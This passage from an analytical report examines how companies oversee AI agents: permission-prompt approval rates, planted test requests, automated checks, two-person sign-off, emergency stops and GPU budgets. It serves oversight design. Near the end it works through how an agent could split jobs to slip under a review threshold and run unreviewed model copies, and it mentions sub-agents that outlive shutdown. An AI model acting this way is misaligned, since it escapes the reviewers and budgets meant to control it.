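of the time, as long as *w* is no greater than *g*. With a new model every 60 days, a 14-day wait covers 23 percent of the time. If AI sped up research so much that a new model arrived every 28 days, the same wait would cover half. A 60-day wait would then keep researchers at least two models behind, so the rule has more effect when progress is faster.

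Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effect of a waiting period using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement to a model.

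Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland thinks this delay matters less than the 14-day wait would if the company kept applying it, because research continues during the delay.

The two-week wait is a company-wide standing approval. One decision keeps the new model out of thousands of possible experiments during that time. Unless someone extends the wait, researchers can then use the model for capabilities research within their usual allocations, without approval for each experiment. Staff can use the wait to look for a reason to hold the model back, but someone then has to act on that reason. If the model had to stay out until a named person approved its use, that person would be under more pressure to look at the results.

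Anthropic also has to decide which jobs the rule covers. Software can easily refuse every job from a new model's agents by checking their credentials. But the rule concerns research that improves capabilities, so the agents could still do other work, such as safety testing. A scheduler can't distinguish the two unless researchers label their jobs correctly, and some jobs are both. For example, an agent that makes training runs 10 percent faster for a safety team also makes them faster for the team building the next model.

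## Testing whether an approval step stops anything

A company that wants to know whether people are checking requests can start with the approval rate. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click by reflex. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93 percent. The rise could mean that users had become careless, or that Claude was proposing fewer bad commands.

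If *b* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *h* the share of dangerous requests that reviewers refuse, and *f* the share of harmless requests that they refuse, then

approval rate = 1 − *bh* − (1 − *b*)*f*.

Suppose reviewers get 2,000 requests a day and two are dangerous, so *b* is 1 in 1,000. Catching both dangerous requests instead of neither lowers the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A 97 percent approval rate means 60 refusals. Those could be the two dangerous requests and 58 that were merely wasteful, or 60 that a bored reviewer picked at random, with a 3 percent chance of stopping each dangerous one.

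The same Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. This suggests that they read some of what they are asked to approve. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, and some may reject one just to ask for a different approach.

### Planting bad requests

To measure *h*, the company has to know which requests are bad, and the surest way is to plant some. It writes requests that reviewers ought to refuse, mixes them with real ones, ensures that approving a planted request has no effect, and counts the refusals. It should also count refusals of harmless requests, because otherwise a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score. The approval step is a rubber stamp for that kind of request if reviewers almost never refuse the planted ones, or refuse them no more often than harmless ones.

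Airports have tested their baggage screeners this way for years. Software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of the added images. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

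Planted images have to look real, or screeners may learn to spot the fakes instead of the weapons. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they found that about a third had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Planted requests for GPUs would have the same problem if they always came from employees nobody had heard of.

The company also needs a fair number of planted requests, because if reviewers refuse 3 out of 20, their true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 38 percent.

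Planting more targets changes what reviewers do, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites an experiment in which misses rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students did 250 ordinary searches with 50 planted targets scattered among them, and were told after each planted target whether they had missed it. The students then found more of the real targets as well.

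Testing can therefore improve an approval step, but the score will overstate what reviewers catch when nobody is testing them. The improvement was also mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. If a company plants only commands that delete data, its reviewers may become more alert to deletions but no better at noticing an unneeded machine. Planting targets is also not always the best remedy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve detection over having two people screen every image.

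### Signs in the ordinary record

Without planting anything, a company can look for three warning signs in its logs.

- **Time per decision.** A reviewer who approves a forty-line plan in two seconds hasn't read it.
- **Refusals by reviewer.** If one of ten colleagues makes nearly all the refusals, either that person gets the difficult requests or the other nine aren't looking.
- **Decline over a session.** If refusals fall steadily between nine o'clock and noon while the requests stay much the same, the reviewers are probably tiring.

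Many teams couldn't check any of these. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and only 20 percent said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

The signs can also mislead. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Approvals rose from 27.9 percent in their earliest reviews to 42.4 percent in their latest, and comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents had improved, reviewers would have been right to approve more and comment less.

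Reviewers who speed up and flag fewer cases may still catch as many problems. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied 360 experts who examined the mammograms of more than a million women in England. Over 200 cases without a long break, the experts sped up from 74 to 55 seconds per woman and went from recalling 4.7 percent of women for further tests to recalling 3.2 percent. In an approval log, this would look like a reviewer losing interest, but the experts found just as many cancers at the end as at the start and gave fewer false alarms. The researchers could tell because they knew which women turned out to have cancer. A company rarely has such a record for its requests, so it has to plant some test requests for which it already knows the right decision.

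Asking reviewers how careful they are reveals little about whether they catch problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks, and many were highly confident even though they missed defects that caused no visible failure. Reviewers who are careful in one task are also not reliably careful in another. Among developers who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely.

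### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic published the largest of these planted-request tests in August 2026, when it made its automated check the default for most Claude Code users. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a test environment. They knew they were in a coding study, but nobody told them which behavior the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

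Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 (89 percent) of the same commands. Anthropic reports that only the check stopped 800 and only a person stopped 6, which means that both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
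| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed the same. Ordinary users refuse 3 percent of all prompts, nearly all of them presumably harmless, so after 50 prompts the testers were refusing dangerous commands only slightly more often than users refuse prompts in general. The comparison is rough because the two groups are different people, but by the test above, the approval step had become close to a rubber stamp.

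Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the planted prompt, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether 14 percent of people are reliably careful or everyone is careful 14 percent of the time. If some people are reliably careful, a company could find them and give them the job, which is partly what airports do when they score each screener.

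### What a person adds to the check

If either a person or the check could refuse a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6 percent. The check would have stopped 937 of these without the person, who would have added 6 and raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

Testers refused 13.6 percent of commands overall. If their refusals had been independent of the software check's, they might have been expected to refuse about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, but they refused six. The commands that the software wrongly allowed were mostly ones that people found difficult too.

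Even 89.6 percent may be too high, because the testers and the check worked separately. People who know that software has already checked something tend to check it less carefully. This is part of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and disregard signs that it is wrong. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants wrote prescriptions with software that warned of errors. When the software failed to warn them, they missed 28.7 percent more errors than they did without software.

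A wrong recommendation can do more harm than a missing warning. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. CNCF proposes giving reviewers of expensive cloud requests a risk score and a recommendation to proceed, which would put them in much the same position.

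*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found automation bias in beginners and experts alike, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. It also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, and developers are usually in the middle of something else when they get a permission prompt.

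### A day with 2,000 requests

Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 requests in a day, two of which are dangerous. Suppose also that people and software catch the same shares of dangerous requests as in Anthropic's study, and that a person takes 30 seconds to review each request.

| Who can refuse | Dangerous requests stopped per day | Dangerous requests let through per day | Hours of human review |
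|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.27 | 1.73 | 16.7 |
| Check only | 1.78 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Either | 1.79 | 0.21 | 16.7 |

The review would take two people all day. If their catch rate fell to 5 percent, as the testers' did after 50 prompts, they would catch one dangerous request every ten days.

The check also wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents in the company's March tests. At that rate, it would block about eight of the 1,998 harmless requests, and nearly one in five of the requests it blocked would be dangerous. A false alarm may cause only a short delay, because an agent can often find another way to do the task.

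Adding the two reviewers to the check stops one more dangerous request about every 88 days, and each of those stops takes about 1,460 hours of reading. At $100 an hour, that costs about $146,000. A company would pay that to prevent the loss of a $2 million database, but not to prevent most mistakes.

The reviewers could instead look only at the ten or so requests that the check blocks each day, which would take five minutes at the same speed. They could then approve requests blocked by mistake, but they wouldn't catch anything the check had missed. If they could overrule the check and refused only 17 percent of the dangerous requests it had blocked, the company would stop 0.3 dangerous requests a day instead of 1.78. People would probably read a blocked request more carefully than an ordinary prompt, though Anthropic's study didn't test this.

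*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues more generally for sending people fewer requests. It says a reviewer who gets hundreds of requests may stop fewer bad ones than a reviewer who gets five, because fatigue sets in long before the request that matters. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

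### Objections to the study

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a database was deleted, and the database may not have been real. Stakes can affect performance. Kunar and colleagues found that untrained volunteers missed fewer cancers in mammograms after reading about the medical importance of the task, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suspect that the decline in attention seen in many laboratory studies is partly due to the lack of real consequences.

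But people don't necessarily pay attention when the consequences are real. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers of systems whose failure could injure people reported approving agent actions without close review more often than other developers did, for most types of action. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than they would be at work.

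The commands were planted as well, and real mistakes may look different. Anthropic tried to address this by having a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions where people approved the actions, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This supports the main result, but users chose which mode to work in, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

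Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the study appeared in a post promoting the check. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that people tire of confirming actions, but pointed out that the check still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

An independent study suggests that the 13.6 percent depends a lot on the kind of prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) showed people from outside the software industry a simulated day in which an assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. The prompts described each action in plain language, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked the seven that went beyond the task 59.6 percent of the time.

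This is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, but Yan's participants had an easier task. They should have blocked more than a third of the actions they saw, and people find common targets more easily than rare ones. They also made only 18 decisions, too few to tire anyone much. Still, people clearly can refuse requests when they understand them and don't get hundreds of them.

### Mistakes that don't look dangerous

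The check did somewhat worse on real mistakes than on planted commands. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and the check missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent, so it is unclear whether the August version was any better.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Anthropic wrote that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and advised against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The advice is sound if the review is careful, but the August study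 suggests that it often isn't.

Automated checks do much worse when an action is ordinary and only the target is wrong. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents with deliberately vague instructions, such as to delete old files without saying whose. Claude Code's check blocked 11 of the 24 actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change (46 percent) and 19 of the 52 permitted ones (37 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The check in OpenAI's Codex missed 93 percent of the unauthorized actions, and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 80 percent.

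The checks had little information to judge by, because in 132 of the 143 bad actions the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Once Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the checks missed only 8 to 26 percent of those 132 actions. When the agents restarted the tasks with the rules provided, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 attempts.

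Some of the remaining misses are troubling for anyone who wants software to refuse unneeded machines. In one run, Codex's check rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Most of its stated reasons mentioned that the action was reversible or small in scale. Starting one more machine with eight GPUs is also reversible and small in scale.

None of these studies planted a request for computing power, but a company could do so with little effort. It could disable the launch and submit a request for eight GPUs for a project that ended last month, naming a real employee as the owner so that the request passes the written rules. If colleagues approved 30 such requests in a row, the 3/*n* rule would put their refusal rate below about 10 percent.

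## Choosing which decisions people should keep

A company whose software makes thousands of requests a day has to choose a few for people to review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends matching human review to an action's risk, its sensitivity and how easily someone can undo it. But people disagree about risk. *Oversight Has a Capacity* found only moderate agreement among reviewers who judged 125 agent actions (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A company will sort decisions more consistently if it uses criteria it can measure.

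### A sorting procedure

1. List the kinds of decision that can lead to a running machine, such as starting a job, raising a quota or editing a rule. Thousands of daily requests may come down to 20 or 30 kinds.
2. For each kind, estimate how long it would take to undo, how much it could cost before someone undid it, and how often the company has made such a decision before.
3. Mark any decision that widens what later requests may do.
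4. Have software refuse what is never allowed and approve what is small, reversible and familiar. Send the rest to a person.
5. Count how many requests reach people in a normal week, and compare the total with the time they have.

The third step matters because a reversible change can have effects that can't be undone. An engineer can restore an edited spending rule in a minute, but the company still has to pay for the machines that started while the edit was in force. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, from reading data to actions that increase what agents can do. Changing the protections on a code branch, creating sub-agents and granting credentials come at the top.

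The fourth step follows *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), which warns that very coarse categories block safe actions and very fine ones take a lot of upkeep. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a Singapore government guide, says software should refuse requests when no approver is available. Otherwise, an agent's requests would succeed most easily when nobody was there to review them, such as overnight.

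If the fifth step shows too many requests, the company should reduce the load on each reviewer rather than expect people to read faster. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. Above it, the company slows requests down, pauses less important agents or adds reviewers. The report also suggests reserving some decisions for people just to keep their skills up.

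The Singapore Consensus would relax approvals as agents prove reliable. This works for common decisions but hardly at all for rare ones. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the rate of serious errors is below 1 percent takes about 300 decisions without one, which would take 30 years for a decision that comes up ten times a year.

### Candidates for human sign-off

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes requiring fresh approval for external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments. That would mean too many approval requests for a company that deploys software all day, and the paper describes the right number of prompts as an open question. Six narrower kinds of decision arise less often and are candidates for human approval.

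A total compute budget is probably the best of them, because one decision limits all the compute used under it. IMDA describes a similar arrangement at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company whose payroll agent can transfer money only up to a ceiling. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets the ceiling at base salaries plus a margin. But a budget, like a quota, doesn't distinguish wanted copies of a model from unwanted ones.

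People should approve rule changes because one edit can affect thousands of later requests. Many edits are trivial, however, so software could accept those that only tighten a spending limit and send those that loosen it to people. Tighter limits can still cause outages.

People should approve new credential issuers, such as another company's system whose tokens can start machines, and let software handle individual credentials. Requests to add an issuer are rare, but a carelessly written trust rule can let in far too many programs, so the approver needs a list of every program the rule would let in.

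Exceptions need human judgment almost by definition, since nobody foresaw the case when writing the rule. But the person who grants one is often in the middle of an outage and has little reason to refuse.

Approving an agent's plan takes less time than approving each command, and users do reject plans fairly often. Reviewers can also improve a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that users of Devin, a coding agent, can comment on a plan or change it during review. Reid and colleagues suggest plan approval as a possible answer for general-purpose agents, whose activities nobody can list in advance. But the agent may later depart from the plan, so software should hold it to the tools and GPU-hours in the plan and require a new approval if it needs more.

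People at AI developers should also keep the decision to release a new model for internal use. It comes up a few times a year, and withdrawing a model becomes harder once staff depend on it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei wants a federal law requiring companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or deploy one internally. The main objection is that the executives who decide also want their researchers to have the model.

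### How two-person approval has worked

Under two-person approval, a request goes ahead only after two people have agreed to it. If each misses 40 percent of bad requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only 16 percent of bad requests (0.4 × 0.4) get past both. In practice, people who check the same thing often make the same mistake.

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee and a second employee assigned to check the transaction both missed the error (Estrada, 2025, *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*). A third employee caught it 90 minutes after the payment posted, because the bank's account balances looked wrong. Citi said its automatic controls would have kept the money from leaving the bank. The bank had ten near misses of at least $1 billion that year.

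The employee who caught the error was looking at different evidence from the two who missed it. A simple limit on payment size would have been more reliable than either of them.

The US Air Force had a more dangerous failure in August 2007, when a B-52 flew from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that nobody had meant to move. Four groups were supposed to check the missiles before takeoff. The first checked them improperly and the other three didn't follow the procedure, according to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, an airman asked a coworker whether one set of missiles was "good to go" and was told it was, and an officer on the bomber then inspected only one of the two sets, which was the harmless one.

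If each of four independent checks missed one error in ten, all four would miss one in 10,000. The checks at Minot weren't independent, because each crew could assume that an earlier one had looked. Crews also routinely took shortcuts, such as hitching up the trailer before the first check, which should take about 45 minutes, was finished. The Air Force had stopped making each crew sign for bomber weapons by serial number, and some people thought "verify" didn't require a physical check. At Barksdale, a crew that followed the procedure found the warheads.

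These cases can't show how often two-person rules work, since a second signature that prevents a mistake rarely makes the news. They do suggest that the second person should look at something the first did not. In *Improving Human Reliability On Checking*, Nakata recommends checkers who took no part in the work. Because most things they check are fine, checkers get used to answering "yes", so Nakata suggests asking questions they can't answer without looking, such as how bright a light is instead of whether it is on. Nakata gives examples but no measurements to support this method, though it takes little effort to try. A second approver for a GPU budget could be required to enter how many GPUs the team is using now.

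Two-person approval takes twice the labor, so it suits rare decisions such as adding a credential issuer. Even organizations with strong reasons to adopt it can be slow to do so. In July 2019, the US National Security Agency had not yet introduced two-person access controls at its data centers, despite its inspector general's recommendations, according to Nextgov's *NSA Isn’t Always Following Its Own Cybersecurity Policies, Watchdog Says* (2019).

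### Cooling-off periods and expiry dates

A cooling-off period is a delay between a decision and its effect, which gives other people time to object. For medium-risk actions, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a notice and a brief window, such as 30 seconds, for the user to cancel. That may be enough for someone watching the screen. For an increase in the GPU budget, a 24-hour delay and a notice to everyone who could object would be more useful. Anthropic's 14-day wait for new models applies the same idea to a whole company.

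Budget cuts should take effect at once, and only increases should wait. An engineer repairing an outage can't wait 24 hours, so the company needs an emergency exception that skips the delay and expires within hours. The delay is useless unless somebody is assigned to review the request during it.

Expiry dates keep old approvals from piling up. The number in force at any time is roughly

approvals granted per week × weeks each one lasts.

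If managers grant two exceptions a week and none expire, 104 are in force after a year. If each expires after 30 days, only about nine are in force at once, and a manager can read through those and ask whether anyone still needs them.

Broader permissions should expire sooner, but they don't always. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy needs new permission to edit files in each session, while permission to run a shell command, which can do far more damage, is permanent for a project or command. CodeBuddy does ask again if a permitted command looks suspicious.

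Managers can also renew approvals without reviewing them, particularly if they can renew everything with one click. It is safer to let an approval lapse unless somebody renews it, and to base the new limit on actual use. Machines can have expiry dates as well, and CNCF expects agents to shut down idle ones automatically under "time-to-live" policies.

### Rehearsing the emergency stop

When someone stops an agent, everything it has started has to stop too. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running after someone terminates the agent that launched them. They recommend passing the shutdown signal down to sub-agents, limiting how long each agent can run, and capping the number of sub-agents. Reviewers also need authority to pause work, revoke an agent's tools and undo its changes.

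Google's "Red Button" can pause all its agents' actions, but a company with such a button won't know whether it works until someone tests it in a rehearsal. The scheduler may restart a program that an engineer has just stopped, and canceling a credential doesn't stop machines that are already running.

1. A tester starts a harmless agent with several sub-agents and machines, without warning the on-call engineer.
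2. The engineer gets an alert and stops the agent using the written instructions.
3. The tester measures the time from the alert until the last program ends, and checks an hour later that nothing has restarted.
4. The team fixes whatever failed and repeats the test.

Any one engineer should be able to stop agents, but restarting them should require two people. If stopping agents on a cluster of 1,000 GPUs takes 20 minutes, they can use up to 333 more GPU-hours. With a delay of more than five and a half hours, like OpenAI's in July, they would use more than 5,500.

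Rehearsals can interrupt real work, which may be why companies avoid them. CNCF reports that fewer than 10 percent have adopted chaos engineering, deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how it recovers. Most companies have probably never rehearsed stopping their agents.

### A team with 1,000 processors

Suppose 25 researchers share 1,000 GPUs, and they and their agents submit 5,000 jobs a day. Spending 30 seconds reviewing each job would take about 42 hours of work a day.

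The GPUs can supply 168,000 GPU-hours a week. The team normally uses 100,000, and its manager approves a budget of 120,000 that expires every Sunday night. To renew it, the manager has to look at a list of how much each person used.

To get about ten reviews a day, the team ranks the 150,000 requests from the last 30 days by size, meaning the number of GPUs multiplied by the time limit, and sets the threshold at the 300th largest. Suppose that is 256 GPU-hours, or 32 GPUs for eight hours. If the jobs above it average 600 GPU-hours, the ten daily reviews cover 0.2 percent of the jobs but 42 percent of the computing. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take two and a half hours a day.

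An agent could easily evade the threshold by splitting its work into smaller jobs. It could run the 250-billion-parameter model on eight H100s for 31 hours without review, because that uses 248 GPU-hours. It could also submit fourteen such jobs at once and renew them as they ended. This would use about 18,800 GPU-hours a week, worth $77,000, which fits within the 20,000 GPU-hours between the team's normal use and its budget. The scheduler would not refuse anyone's job, so researchers might not notice.

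The team can prevent most of this by adding up each person's unreviewed jobs and sending a reviewer any job that would push the total for the past 24 hours above 1,000 GPU-hours. The average researcher uses about 330 a day in small jobs, so few would reach the limit. A bad set of requests could then use at most 1,000 GPU-hours a day, worth $4,100 and enough for five copies of the model. If nobody looked until the weekly renewal, the loss could reach 7,000 GPU-hours, or about $29,000. Checking a daily list of the largest users would limit the loss to roughly one day's use.

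An agent's jobs must count toward the total of the person it works for. If each agent had its own allowance, ten agents could use 10,000 GPU-hours a day, and an agent that could issue credentials could create any number of allowances.

Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the agent. If the agent describes its job as "a small follow-up test" and the reviewer reads nothing else, the approval rests entirely on the agent's own description. The form should take the number of GPUs, the time limit and the person's recent use directly from the scheduler's records. The agent should supply only the reason, with a link to the code.

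Each month, someone outside the review group plants ten bad requests among the 300 or so real ones, set up so that they can't launch even if approved. If reviewers have refused 24 of the 30 planted over three months, their true refusal rate for such requests is probably between 61 and 92 percent. The tester also submits one large job in small pieces, to check that the software adds the pieces up. If reviewers refuse only a few of the planted requests, the team could raise the threshold and give reviewers more time for each request. It should then lower the weekly budget, because more jobs will start without review.

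## Forecasting when sign-off becomes a formality

A team that reviews its ten largest jobs a day may have to give that up once its agents submit ten times as many. A supplier can also end reviews by changing a default setting. To forecast when this will happen, one needs a definition that somebody can check. Sign-off on one kind of decision counts as a formality if, at most of the large organizations that make such decisions, either of these is true:

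- more than half of the requests take effect without anyone approving them individually, or
- people do approve them, but would refuse fewer than one in ten planted bad requests.

Logs and surveys can settle the first point, but the second needs a test that few companies run, so sign-off can become a formality without anyone noticing.

### How quickly one default changed

Claude Code is the best-dated example. On March 24, 2026, Anthropic released a preview of auto mode, its automated check. At that time Claude Code asked for approval of every file change and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. Anthropic opened auto mode to all users on July 10 and made it the default for several plans on August 14, 143 days after the preview. In late October it extended the default to most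 Claude apps on three of those plans.

Large customers have moved more slowly. In August, Anthropic planned to switch enterprise accounts within about a month, but in October it was still promising to email their administrators before the switch, which suggests that at least some had not switched yet. However, an administrator can change the setting for a whole company at once, as Garner Health did for its 550 employees.

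Companies have a financial reason to switch to auto mode. Anthropic reports that business users who have it submit about 25 percent more code changes, though the busiest developers may have been the first to adopt it. The automated check is also improving. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks testing it with made-up attacks, and after Anthropic made fixes, the share it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Human reviewers are unlikely to become more attentive that quickly.

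Reviewers also have more to read. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the changes added up to more than 24 hours of estimated work on 8 percent of contributors' days, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI warns that the estimates are imperfect and give only an upper limit on the time saved. Still, a colleague reviewing the changes from one of those days has to check more than an experienced engineer could have written in a day without AI.

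### Why a straight line to 100 percent misleads

Many Claude Code users had stopped approving some commands before the default changed. In June, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written at least one rule that let Claude run certain shell commands without asking. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. At that rate it would reach 100 percent in about 50 weeks, around June 2027.

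Adoption seldom follows a straight line, because the keenest users go first and some people never join. A common model is the logistic curve, in which the share *p* grows at a rate of

*kp*(1 − *p*/*K*),

where *K* is the highest share it can reach and *k* sets the speed. The June figures fit a ceiling of 80 percent as well as one of 100 percent, but the three forecasts soon diverge:

| Share of users with a rule | Straight line | Curve with a ceiling of 100% | Curve with a ceiling of 80% |
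|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 26 weeks | 28 weeks | 42 weeks |
| 90% | 41 weeks | 55 weeks | Never |
| 99% | 50 weeks | 115 weeks | Never |

The new default makes all three curves doubtful. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let commands skip the check. Most of the rules were about that broad, so users in auto mode have little reason to write more. The share with a rule could therefore stall at 60 percent even if hardly anyone still approved commands.

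The 49.5 percent figure also counts people who have written a rule, not commands that ran without approval. Other figures from Anthropic suggest that approval had already declined further than this implies. About 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These groups overlap, so one can't add the percentages. None of the figures covers production systems separately, and companies usually restrict those more than a developer's own machine.

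### What analysts and vendors expect

Gartner, a research and advisory company, published the most relevant forecast in December 2025. According to Itential's *Gartner Predicts 2026*, Gartner expects the share of IT operations workflows with a human in the loop to fall from 95 percent in 2025 to 40 percent by 2028. It also expects 70 percent of enterprises to use AI agents in running their infrastructure by 2029, up from less than 5 percent in 2025. Itential sells software for controlling such agents, so it has an interest in publicizing these numbers. Gartner (2026) also expects 60 percent of IT operations tools to include agents by 2028.

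The people who run IT departments seem to expect slower change. Gartner (2025) surveyed over 700 chief information officers, who expected AI alone to do 25 percent of IT work by 2030 and people using AI to do the rest. Both forecasts could be right if people stop approving routine repairs but spend more time on design and unusual faults. But "human in the loop" is vague, and the remaining 40 percent in the first forecast could include cases where someone clicks "approve" without reading.

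Results so far favor the slower forecast. Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 infrastructure and operations leaders in late 2025 and found that 28 percent of their AI projects fully succeeded, while 20 percent failed outright. The leaders most often saw failures in automatic repair and agent-run workflows, the uses that would remove human approval. Many leaders with a failed project said they had expected too much, too fast.

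Writing for IBM in *From infrastructure as code to autonomous infrastructure operations*, Ross (2026) says the question is "no longer whether infrastructure operations will become more autonomous" but whether companies are ready to govern them. The article then recommends IBM's products for governing them.

The boldest dated forecast for AI laboratories comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

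The main evidence for the forecast is METR's fall assessment of Anthropic, in which METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the company's recent acceleration. A laboratory that reached this point would gain little from having a person approve each experiment. It might keep the approvals anyway for safety, which the forecast doesn't rule out because it covers only what AI can do, not what companies will allow.

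These forecasts change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's middle estimate for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had hardly changed. Less than three months later they shortened their timelines sharply, because the speedup implied by METR's figures had less than a 4 percent chance under even their most aggressive model.

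### How older forecasts turned out

Engineers have been predicting self-managing computers for 25 years. In March 2001, IBM's research director, Paul Horn, proposed "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that controls breathing and heartbeat without conscious thought. eWeek's *IBM Pushes Autonomic Computing* reported that IBM launched a public campaign that October. In November, the IBM executive Irving Wladawsky-Berger described a computer that manages itself: "If it needs more computing power, it just goes and gets it".

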